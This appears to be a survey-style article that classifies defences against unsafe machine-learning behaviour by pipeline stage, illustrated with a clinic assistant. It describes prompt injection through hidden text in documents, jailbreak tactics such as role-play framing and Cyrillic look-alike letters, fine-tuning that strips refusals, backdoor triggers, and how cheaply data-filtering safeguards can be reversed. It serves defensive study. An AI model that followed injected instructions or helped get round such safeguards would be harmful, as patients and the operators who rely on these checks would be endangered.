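# Classifying defences against unsafe machine-learning behaviour by pipeline stage

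## The machine-learning pipeline and four ways its models fail

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such models answer medical questions, write software and sort photographs, and they can fail in ways that ordinary software does not. They may invent facts, break down on inputs crafted to mislead them, produce harmful content, or reveal records from their training data. Researchers have built many defences against these four failures. One way to classify the defences is by what each one changes: the data, the training procedure, the architecture (the design of the model and of the system around it), or what happens when someone queries the finished model.

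Developers usually combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This practice is called defence in depth, and the hope is that one safeguard will stop what another misses. To judge whether it will, readers need to know what each safeguard acts on, which requires some knowledge of the pipeline that leads from raw text to an answer.

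### From raw text to an answer

Most developers keep large parts of their pipeline secret, but the K2 Team (2026) published nearly all of theirs in *K2-Horizon*. The team, based at the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, built six language models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next.

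Developers start by assembling text. The K2 Team used web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of this text were synthetic, meaning that the team's own software pipelines generated them. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Before using raw web text, developers reduce it to plain text, give extra weight to sources they trust, such as Wikipedia and books, and remove duplicate web addresses and documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these steps more fully.

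The developers also choose an architecture. Most leading language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and use a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each part of the text bears on the others. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that most layers contain many parallel sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. As a result, only roughly 23 billion of the model's 375 billion parameters are used to process any one token. The values that the layers compute for a particular input are called the model's activations, and they differ with every input even though the parameters of a finished model stay the same.

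Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of learning. The model receives a stretch of text and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. A formula called the loss then scores the prediction. For language models it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed, so that a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The training software works out how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

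θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. This is a gradient update, and pretraining is a very long series of them. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 15.1 trillion tokens in this way.

That loss does not depend on whether a passage is true, decent or confidential. A model lowers its loss by predicting whatever the corpus contains, so its parameters absorb toxic and private material from the internet. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this process through a model's whole lifecycle.

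Many developers now add an intermediate phase, called midtraining, that uses more specialised text. The term has no settled meaning, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and posttraining. Midtraining for the largest K2-Horizon model used another 1.9 trillion tokens with the same next-token objective, and gradually increased the length of text the model could handle.

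Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and gradient updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The smaller model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through all three after pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Most models also learn to refuse dangerous requests during post-training.

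The last stage is inference, the use of the finished model. The model's input combines the user's question with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, and often with documents that a search tool has fetched. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule selects a token, for instance the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

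An image classifier has a shorter pipeline than a chatbot. It trains on labelled images and outputs a probability for each possible label, and its loss measures the gap between the prediction and the true label. The gradient update is the same. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect one another, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty keeps the parameters within bounds so that the model does not fit its training set too closely. A classifier usually has no counterpart to a chatbot's long post-training, and it returns its answer in one step rather than token by token.

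### Four failures in one clinic

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer questions from staff and patients. Few health systems can afford to train a language model from scratch, and privacy rules often lead them to models they can run on their own machines, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*. The clinic therefore downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and trains it further on its own patient notes. It also lets the assistant read referral letters and other incoming documents.

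A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a nurse might ask an assistant for a child's dose of an uncommon drug and get an exact figure that appears in no guideline. The model always produces a next token, even if its training text didn't settle the question, and an invented number looks just like a correct one. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the 2026 edition of the safety report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself is more cautious, concluding that current techniques reduce such failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It also warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. A nurse who has seen a thousand correct doses is presumably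 less likely to check the next one.

The second failure is adversarial fragility, a model's tendency to fail on inputs crafted to make it fail. Suppose a referral letter contains a line of white text on a white page that tells any software reading it to recommend a certain painkiller, and the assistant follows the instruction. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The attack works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of the letter as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for commands. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into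 a web form.

Goh and colleagues suggest that such attacks could arrive through imported clinical notes, but they report no case. The nearest measurement comes from Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 patient dialogues and ran each three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without malicious instructions inserted into the patient's message partway through the dialogue. The models recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 runs with the injection and 4 of 108 without it. In a follow-up on three leading models of 2025, injections led the models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs. These results do not carry over directly to the clinic, because the researchers altered the user's own message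 instead of planting text in a document, and every model they tested has since had successors.

For an image classifier the same weakness takes the form of an adversarial example, an input with a small alteration that changes the model's answer. Duddu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its true label, f the model, ℓ the loss, and δ an alteration no larger than a limit ε. The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Images suit this attack because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which lets the attacker follow the gradient much as training does when it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Attackers have used such alterations to make classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

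Unsafe output is content that is harmful in itself or that helps someone do harm. The clinic's assistant produces it when it answers a user who asks what dose of an opioid will make a patient addicted. Goh and colleagues cite a very similar question from MedSafetyBench, a set of medical requests that models should refuse. The user needs no tricks if the model has never learned to refuse. If it has, the user may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained or configured to refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction or role-play. Others disguise the wording, for instance by replacing a few letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same.

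A jailbreak therefore involves two failures, since it exploits adversarial fragility to obtain unsafe output. The person who types a jailbreak is the attacker and wants the forbidden answer, whereas the nurse who opens the referral letter is a victim of the attack. Usage varies, and Vassilev and colleagues also count it as prompt injection, which they call "direct", when users override the operator's instructions themselves.

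The last failure, privacy leakage, is the disclosure of information about people or records, mainly those in the training data. For example, someone might give the assistant a patient's name and the date of a visit, and it continues with sentences from that patient's file. The underlying cause is memorisation, in which a model's parameters store particular training records that may later be recovered. Duddu and colleagues define a classifier's memorisation of a record as how much more probable the record's correct label becomes when the model is trained with the record than without it. Large models memorise more, and so do models trained on data with many duplicates, such as clinical notes, where doctors copy text from one visit to the next.

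Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested almost exactly the clinic's situation. They continued pretraining an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients, then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient. Prompts containing facts that a casual acquaintance might have, such as age, occupation and number of children, recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when prompted with the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and location), the model reproduced passages of the patient's notes word for word in 95.9% of its outputs.

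About 36% of the matching tokens were harmless template phrases found in every medical record. But the model also leaked diagnoses. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers compared, for each diagnosis, patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's disclosures identified patients who had had an abortion with a score of 0.91 and patients with HIV with a score of 0.82. The study included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the researchers regard it as an upper bound on the harm.

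A model's behaviour can also reveal whether a given record was in its training data. Working this out is called membership inference. If everyone in the data attended an HIV clinic, knowing that a person's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis. The attack relies on models' tendency to behave differently on records they were trained on. It has had little success against large language models so far, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which it barely beat random guessing in most settings.

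Of the four failures, only adversarial fragility requires an attacker by definition. Hallucination can happen without one, so Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks, although an attacker can make false answers more frequent by planting medical misinformation in the training data. Unsafe output and privacy leakage can occur with or without an attacker. Even without one, a patient in distress may ask a plain question and get a dangerous answer, and a receptionist asking for help with a letter may be shown someone's history.

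The difference affects how well a test result predicts risk. When nobody is attacking, the error rate on a representative sample of ordinary questions is a reasonable estimate of the risk. But an attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it, so a defence that stops 99% of known attacks may offer little protection against a patient opponent. Vassilev and colleagues note that most defences in this area are supported by their record in practice, not by a proof of security, and may fail against the next method of attack.

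### What the stage of a defence decides

The stage at which a defence acts determines who can use it. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. The clinic cannot change the web text its model learned from, but it can decide which of its own notes to train on, how to run that training, which documents the assistant may open, and what checks to place on questions and answers. If it had rented a model over the internet instead, it would control little beyond the input and how it uses the output.

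The stages differ just as widely in cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a change to the pretraining data has no effect until the model is pretrained again. Post-training is much cheaper to repeat. For the largest K2-Horizon model, it took 13.3 days, and the supervised part used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the number used in pretraining. A check that runs at inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so an operator can revise it within hours of learning about a new jailbreak, but it adds computation or delay to each query.

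Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can recall them, and people can run the model without being monitored. The download includes any refusals trained into the parameters, but not the filters on the developer's servers. Anyone with the parameters can resume training to remove those refusals, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. If the developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, someone who wants it back has to find it and teach it to the model. Researchers call the amount of further training or internal modification a safeguard can survive its tamper resistance.

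Most people who modify a published model mean no harm. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes how people routinely fine-tune, compress and re-share such models, and the clinic did much the same when it trained its copy on patient notes. Those notes entered the parameters after the original developer had finished, so the developer could not have kept them out, however carefully it chose its own training data.

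## Rules for assigning a defence to a stage

A clinic that trains an assistant on patient notes has several ways to stop it from repeating them. Deleting names and dates from the notes before training is a data-stage defence, because it changes what the model learns from. Adding random noise to every gradient update, so that no single note leaves a clear trace in the parameters, is a training-stage defence. Defences at this stage change the objective or the rule for updating the parameters. The clinic could also keep everything the model learns from the notes in an add-on module that loads only for clinical staff. This is an architecture-stage defence, because it changes how the model or the system around it is built so that some behaviour can be removed or is blocked by construction. A program that searches each answer for patient details before anyone sees it is an inference-stage defence.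 Defences at this stage act on inputs, activations, decoding or outputs at query time, without changing the parameters.

A defence is assigned to a stage according to what it changes directly. Deleting a name from the training notes also alters the model's parameters and answers, but only because the data changed first, so it counts as a change to the data. In doubtful cases, it helps to compare the pipeline with and without the defence and list what the developer had to do differently. If the list has two items and the defence relies on both, it gets two labels.

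### Where a failure starts, where an attacker acts and where it shows

People often sort defences instead by where the failure originates, where the attacker acts, or where the failure appears. Suppose an attacker plants false medical advice on a website, a developer trains a model on the page, and the model later repeats the advice to a nurse. The failure originates in the data, where the attacker also acts, and appears at inference. When someone extracts a patient's file with a prompt, the failure again originates before release, but the attacker acts only at inference. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, draw each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step the attack affects.

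Neither where an attack enters the pipeline nor where the failure appears determines a defence's stage. The developer could stop the false advice by filtering web pages or by checking finished answers against a medical reference, which are defences at different stages against the same attack. Sorting defences by where failures appear would be even less useful, because a model produces nothing until someone queries it, so nearly every defence would be assigned to the inference stage.

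The test also depends on which model the defence protects, so the first step is to identify that model. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, mostly at European start-ups, and six described several uses of machine learning within a project or several separate pipelines. One said that the models were "chained one after the other". A content filter is often a trained model with its own data and objective, but relative to the assistant it protects, it is an inference-stage defence, however much training went into it.

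### How published schemes divide the pipeline

An early scheme, in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), sorts defences against manipulation into two phases, training and inference, by when the attack occurs. It therefore places adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs crafted to fool it, under inference-time attacks, although the developer finishes this training before anyone queries the model. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) puts the same method in the training stage. The placements differ only because the later scheme classifies defences by when the defender acts rather than when the attacker does.

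For privacy, Papernot and colleagues classify defences by where the defender adds random noise: to the data, to the quantity that training minimises, to the parameters or to the finished model's predictions. For example, software can add noise to the data when collecting usage statistics by having each user send the true answer with some probability and a random one otherwise. Noise added at any of these points can provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result, so differential privacy is a guarantee that doesn't belong to a single stage. The choice of stage still matters in practice because noise added to predictions has to grow with the number of queries the model answers, which reduces accuracy, whereas a model that learned its parameters under noise can answer any number of queries without further loss of privacy.

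Fairness research divides its methods similarly. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing adjusts its predictions. These correspond roughly to the data, training and inference stages, with no separate stage for architecture. But *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing language models, uses similar terms for steps within a single query. Its "preprocessing" modifies the prompt, "intraprocessing" guides the choice of tokens, and "postprocessing" monitors the output, so all three are inference-stage defences.

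Wu and colleagues divide the pipeline into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. They set the boundaries by what the defender controls at each point. Before training, the defender can choose both the data and the architecture, so their scheme groups defences that act on either. The test separates these defences because cleaning a dataset and redesigning a network are different tasks with different effects. After training, the defender may have only a finished model from an untrusted source and a few clean examples. The main worry is then a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. One remedy removes neurons that clean inputs do not activate, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Under the test, this is a training-stage defence because directly editing finished parameters also updates them.

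That survey covers only image classifiers, and it uses some terms differently than language-model developers do. Its "pre-training" stage comes before any training, and its "post-training" stage begins after training ends.

The "full stack" survey by Wang and colleagues follows a language model from data preparation through pretraining and post-training to deployment and commercial use. This order helps readers find the literature on a given phase, but it splits some methods across sections. The survey covers filtering harmful text out of the pretraining corpus under both data safety and pretraining safety. It also separates model editing, which changes particular facts or behaviours in a finished model, from unlearning, which tries to remove them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap considerably and say they keep them apart for readability. That is a fair reason in a survey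 of more than 800 papers, but it gives little help in placing a new method that does both.

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) draw far more boundaries in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, which has 32 stages in four layers (data, model, distribution and application), plus 12 operational sub-stages and nine governance categories. They start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed or how someone could reach it. For instance, they separate supervised fine-tuning from preference tuning because a person who prepares example answers can plant malicious instructions in them, while a person who ranks answers can corrupt the rankings from which the model learns its preferences. The scheme also improves on catalogues such as that of Vassilev and colleagues, which Batzolis and colleagues criticise for compressing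 everything before deployment into a single training phase.

The extra stages make the model more complex, which Batzolis and colleagues call its most fundamental limitation. They suggest that organisations begin with the four layers and add detail later. They describe their boundary rule as a guiding heuristic, not a formal procedure. The extra stages should help a company work out who could have tampered with a model, but they are less helpful for deciding what a given defence does to it.

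*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) classifies defences by pipeline phase (data, training or inference) and by whether they prevent or mitigate hallucinations. The survey defines prevention and mitigation in two ways. Under its coding rules, prevention changes the data or the training process, and mitigation improves or trims an answer that already contains a hallucination. A later passage instead treats defences applied up to the end of pretraining as prevention and later ones as mitigation. The survey classes reinforcement learning from human feedback as mitigation, which fits the later definition but not the coding rules. It classes fine-tuning as prevention, although fine-tuning also comes after pretraining. It also lists as prevention a method that samples several answers and keeps the most common one, although this method changes neither the data nor the training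 process.

Retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use in its answer, raises a different problem. Lamba and colleagues put it under "data" because it treats hallucinations that arise from skewed or contradictory training data, but it leaves the training data unchanged. The survey cites the same retrieval study under mitigation and, as "knowledge grounding", under prevention. Its coding rules do allow several labels for a study that affects several stages, to avoid artificial distinctions, and that rule is worth keeping.

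### Hard cases

Most defences make one change and need one label. The cases below are harder to classify. When a defence has two labels, the first names the change that contributes most to its effect.

| Defence | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | Leaves chosen tokens in the training text but does not train the model to predict them | Data and training |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose what it learned from a forget set while keeping its performance on a retain set | Training |
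| Gradient routing | Sends the updates from chosen data into chosen parameters, which the developer can later delete | Architecture and training |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents at query time and adds them to the model's input | Inference |
| Randomised smoothing | Classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer | Inference, often with data |
| Warning tags | Marks harmful training text with a tag, which software uses at query time to check or steer the output | Data and inference |

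Loss masking looks at first like a pure training-stage defence, because the text file does not change. The developer multiplies each token's loss by a number m, which is 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for masked ones:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Apart from m, this is the ordinary pretraining loss, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is its predicted probability. If the developer masks every token in a document, the document contributes nothing to the gradient, as if it had been deleted (apart from small effects of how the software averages the loss). Deleting documents is thus the extreme case of masking, and it would be odd to put the two in different stages. But no edit to the text can have the same effect as masking a few tokens in the middle of a page, because deleting them would also remove them from the context the model uses to predict the rest. The second label is needed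 because the developer has to alter the loss to mask those tokens.

Unlearning can be a data-stage or a training-stage defence, depending on the procedure. If the developer retrains the model from scratch without the forget set, only the data changes, so the defence belongs to the data stage. Usually, the developer instead keeps the model and continues training it with an objective that penalises knowledge of the forget set. The new objective makes this a training-stage defence, and the forget set doesn't change that classification because it serves as an input to the objective.

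Anti-backdoor learning, a method in the survey by Wu and colleagues, needs two stage labels, one for detecting poisoned examples and one for the training that follows. Models tend to learn a backdoor trigger unusually fast, so the method sets aside examples whose loss drops sharply early in training. It then trains the model to undo what it learned from them. The survey discusses the method at both stages.

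Gradient routing is a training-stage defence because it changes the update rule. Its architecture label is listed first, however, because its purpose is to produce a model with a removable part. Parameters can be deleted from an ordinary model too, but the knowledge they hold is usually mixed up with everything else the model can do. Gradient routing is not a data-stage defence, because the model still learns from all of the text and the method changes only where the model stores what it learns.

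Retrieval is not an architecture-stage defence, even though adding a search engine changes the system around the model. The architecture label requires that the change remove some behaviour or block it by construction, and a model with the right guideline in its input can still misread it and invent a dose. Withholding an email tool from an assistant does qualify, because no prompt injection can then make the assistant send an email. Retrieval gains a second label when developers also train the model to work with the retrieved documents. The retrieval system that Lamba and colleagues use in their cost comparison needed such training.

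Randomised smoothing acts at inference, but ordinary image classifiers do poorly on the noisy images it produces. Developers therefore often train the classifier on noisy images too, in which case the defence is also labelled as a data-stage defence. A variant called denoised smoothing avoids this training by placing a separate noise-removing network in front of the classifier. Wu and colleagues list denoised smoothing under inference, and the test gives the same result because the protected classifier is unchanged.

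Warning tags depend on both tagged training data and software that uses the tags at query time. Without that software, the tags may do little to stop harmful output, and the software has nothing to use if the training data is untagged. Labelling the defence with both stages also reveals a weakness, because published parameters carry the association between tag and text but not the software that uses it.

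Adversarial training, one of the most common families of defences, can belong to either the data stage or the training stage. Papernot and colleagues describe its early form, in which researchers added correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training set. This is a data-stage defence if the set of examples is fixed and added once. Later versions are training-stage defences because they generate new examples against the model's current parameters as training proceeds, which makes the attack part of the objective. Nearly all modern work uses the later form.

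Refusal training can fall under either the data stage or the training stage. Strictly speaking, mixing example refusals into an existing fine-tuning set changes only the data, although Zhang and colleagues class such tuning as a training-time defence. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning change the objective. Developers often combine the two approaches, and training is then the more useful first label because the rewards and preferences determine what the model is optimised for.

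### What has no stage

Much safety work changes neither the model nor how it handles a query, so it gets no label under the test. The largest example is evaluation, including red teaming, in which a team attacks its own model to find weaknesses. Red teaming leads to a defence only when the team acts on the findings, and the stage depends on what the team then changes. Monitoring after release is an inference-stage defence if it blocks an answer before the user sees it, but not if it only logs answers for someone to read later. Rules about who may open an account or download the parameters also get no label, because they leave the model's behaviour the same for everyone who has access.

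Batzolis and colleagues address much of this gap, and their examples show that it matters. They include the retirement of old models, whose parameters may still contain extractable data and whose access keys may still work. The clinic could have excellent defences at all four stages and still leak its notes from a forgotten copy on a disk. The paper also gives separate stages to packaging, signing and distributing model files, where an attacker can insert malicious code without changing what the model has learned.

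Regulation relies heavily on activities that the four stages omit. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from a US framework, a European law and an international standard by the part of the lifecycle they concern. Of the 11 that apply to data and model development, ten shape decisions such as which data to use. All 22 that apply at or after the handover to distribution require evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. They acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive, and another analyst might place some provisions differently. Even so, a classification of defences clearly cannot serve as a compliance checklist.

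### Whether stage is the right axis

One fair objection to classifying defences by stage is that the stage does not show which threat a defence addresses or how it works, which is what people want to know. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this objection. They tested three training-time and 13 inference-time defences on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open-weight model with weak safety training, using 50 harmful instructions. AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, succeeded 92% of the time against the undefended model. Among the training-time defences, tuning on safe examples reduced this rate only to 88% and a reinforcement-learning method to 85%, but unlearning reduced it to 18%. Among the inference-time defences, a filter that rejects improbable-looking text left the rate at 90%, while a classifier that screens prompts reduced it to zero.

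Defences within each stage vary so widely that the stage barely predicts a defence's strength, at least for this attack on this rather old model. The defence's mechanism explains more of the variation. AutoDAN writes prompts that read like ordinary language, so a filter that looks for gibberish catches few of them.

Sorting by other criteria can also reveal patterns that sorting by stage hides. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) covers agents, systems in which a language model plans and uses tools. It sorts vulnerabilities by whether they affect an agent's perception, reasoning, action or interaction with other agents. Of 85 papers, 66% dealt with perception, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection, and only 4.7% with actions such as misusing a tool. Most of these problems occur at query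 time, so a table of stages could easily have obscured the imbalance.

Their categories also seem fairly easy to apply. A second person independently classified 15 of the papers and agreed with the first on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, though, and vulnerabilities may be easier to sort than defences. Lamba and colleagues hope that others who apply their lifecycle rules would reach broadly consistent results, but admit that some subjectivity remains.

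Classifying defences by stage helps answer questions about access, cost and copying that a list of threats leaves open. It is not meant to measure a defence's strength. Classifying by threat also tends to list the same defence more than once, because one defence often addresses several threats. For example, removing personal details from training data reduces both accidental leaks and deliberate extraction.

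A classification can use more than one axis. Wu and colleagues sort first by stage and then by the type of attack within it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) first classifies threats by severity and setting, then maps each defence to a phase of the lifecycle and to the attacks it weakens. Either order produces a grid, and mechanism can then explain the differences between defences in the same cell. For instance, tuning on safe examples and unlearning share a cell in the results from Zhang and colleagues. The clinic could apply either to its own copy of a model, and neither would need extra software at query time. But one stopped most of AutoDAN's attacks and the other hardly any, and to find out why, the clinic would have to look at what each one does to the parameters.

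## Data stage: removing harmful knowledge and harmful text

A developer who does not want a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus can delete the relevant documents from the training data before pretraining. This is most attractive for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. By 2025, several large companies said they filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found none that had precisely described what it removed or how well its filter worked.

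### A filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues openly developed a data filter and used it to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, along with an unfiltered model for comparison. The filter targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on subjects such as viral genetics. The answers are harmless in themselves, and the test is a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish.

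The pipeline starts with a blocklist of technical terms. To build it, the researchers gave 15,231 papers on hazardous biology to a large language model, which picked out terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing and then checked each one for relevance. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) and "bioinformatics". Software then searched every document for these terms, which took almost no computation. The 91.58% of pretraining documents with fewer than two terms went straight into the training set.

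The pipeline passed the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was hazardous, and the pipeline deleted any document that scored above 0.0105, keeping only those the classifier rated almost certainly harmless.

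The researchers then trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with a larger share of scientific writing. They repeated a little of the filtered models' data to reach the same total. The "strong" version of the filter deletes everything the blocklist catches, without using the classifier. The "weak" version does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining.

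| Filter | Documents removed (pretraining / midtraining) | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.42% / 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. For the multiple-choice test, the researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without reading them. In the cloze test, they measured how probable the model made each answer without showing it the alternatives, which leaves less room for guessing. The cloze test is probably the better measure of what a model has learned, and the strong filter reduced the score on it to chance.

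Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average score fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by nearly two points with the weak one. Almost all of that rise came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

Building the two-step filter and running it over all the data added only 0.83% to the computation of a training run. Closing a gap in the filter takes far more computation because it means repeating the training run, which took about five days on 128 high-end processors for each model.

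### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches. Precision is the share of the caught documents that really are hazardous. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains 20 hazardous ones, and a filter deletes 50 documents, 19 of them hazardous. Then

recall = 19 / 20 = 95%

precision = 19 / 50 = 38%

The filter has missed one hazardous document and deleted 31 harmless ones. If the developer raises the threshold, the filter might delete only 16 documents, 15 of them hazardous. Precision would rise to 94%, but recall would fall to 75%, leaving five hazardous documents in the training data.

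At the scale of pretraining, even a filter with high recall misses many hazardous documents. The web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used had about 410 million documents. If 2% of a corpus that size were hazardous, a filter with 95% recall would miss 410,000 of them. They therefore favoured recall. On a test set of papers and web pages, their blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

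Precision on the real corpus may have been much worse. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two steps together deleted 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone (the strong filter). If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted were harmless. The general tests did not detect the loss, but it might matter to a clinic using the model, since the blocklist includes "immunosuppressive therapies" and "inactivated vaccine".

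### How much further training the filter survives

O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to recover the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training defences in the comparison. Those defences included circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

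Fine-tuning on harmless text can also remove a safeguard. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the hazardous biology scores of models trained on filtered data.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard costs less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the attacker's main obstacle, and creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Nobody has yet measured how much effort it takes to assemble a dataset good enough for the attack.

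Filtering works poorly when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, without the proteins of viruses. In the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, this made predictions about mutations in viral proteins clearly worse and left predictions about other proteins almost unaffected. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while those for influenza's family barely changed. The researchers then recovered the lost performance by fine-tuning their models on the removed sequences, which came from a public database. This cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

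*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even less resistance to fine-tuning after removing medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about one token for every 200,000 in pretraining, was enough to bring the filtered model level with an unfiltered one.

The two studies used tests of different difficulty, which may explain why this result seems to directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict the text of medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can improve at this partly by learning the articles' style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer factual questions, which probably requires more than that.

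Their own proposal is to use some of the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, the software takes one step that raises the loss on removed medical text instead of lowering it:

θ ← θ + η′ · ∂L/∂θ

This reverses the sign of the usual gradient update, using a separate step size η′, and so adds a training-stage defence to the filter. In the largest model, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only the length of about fifteen novels. Performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

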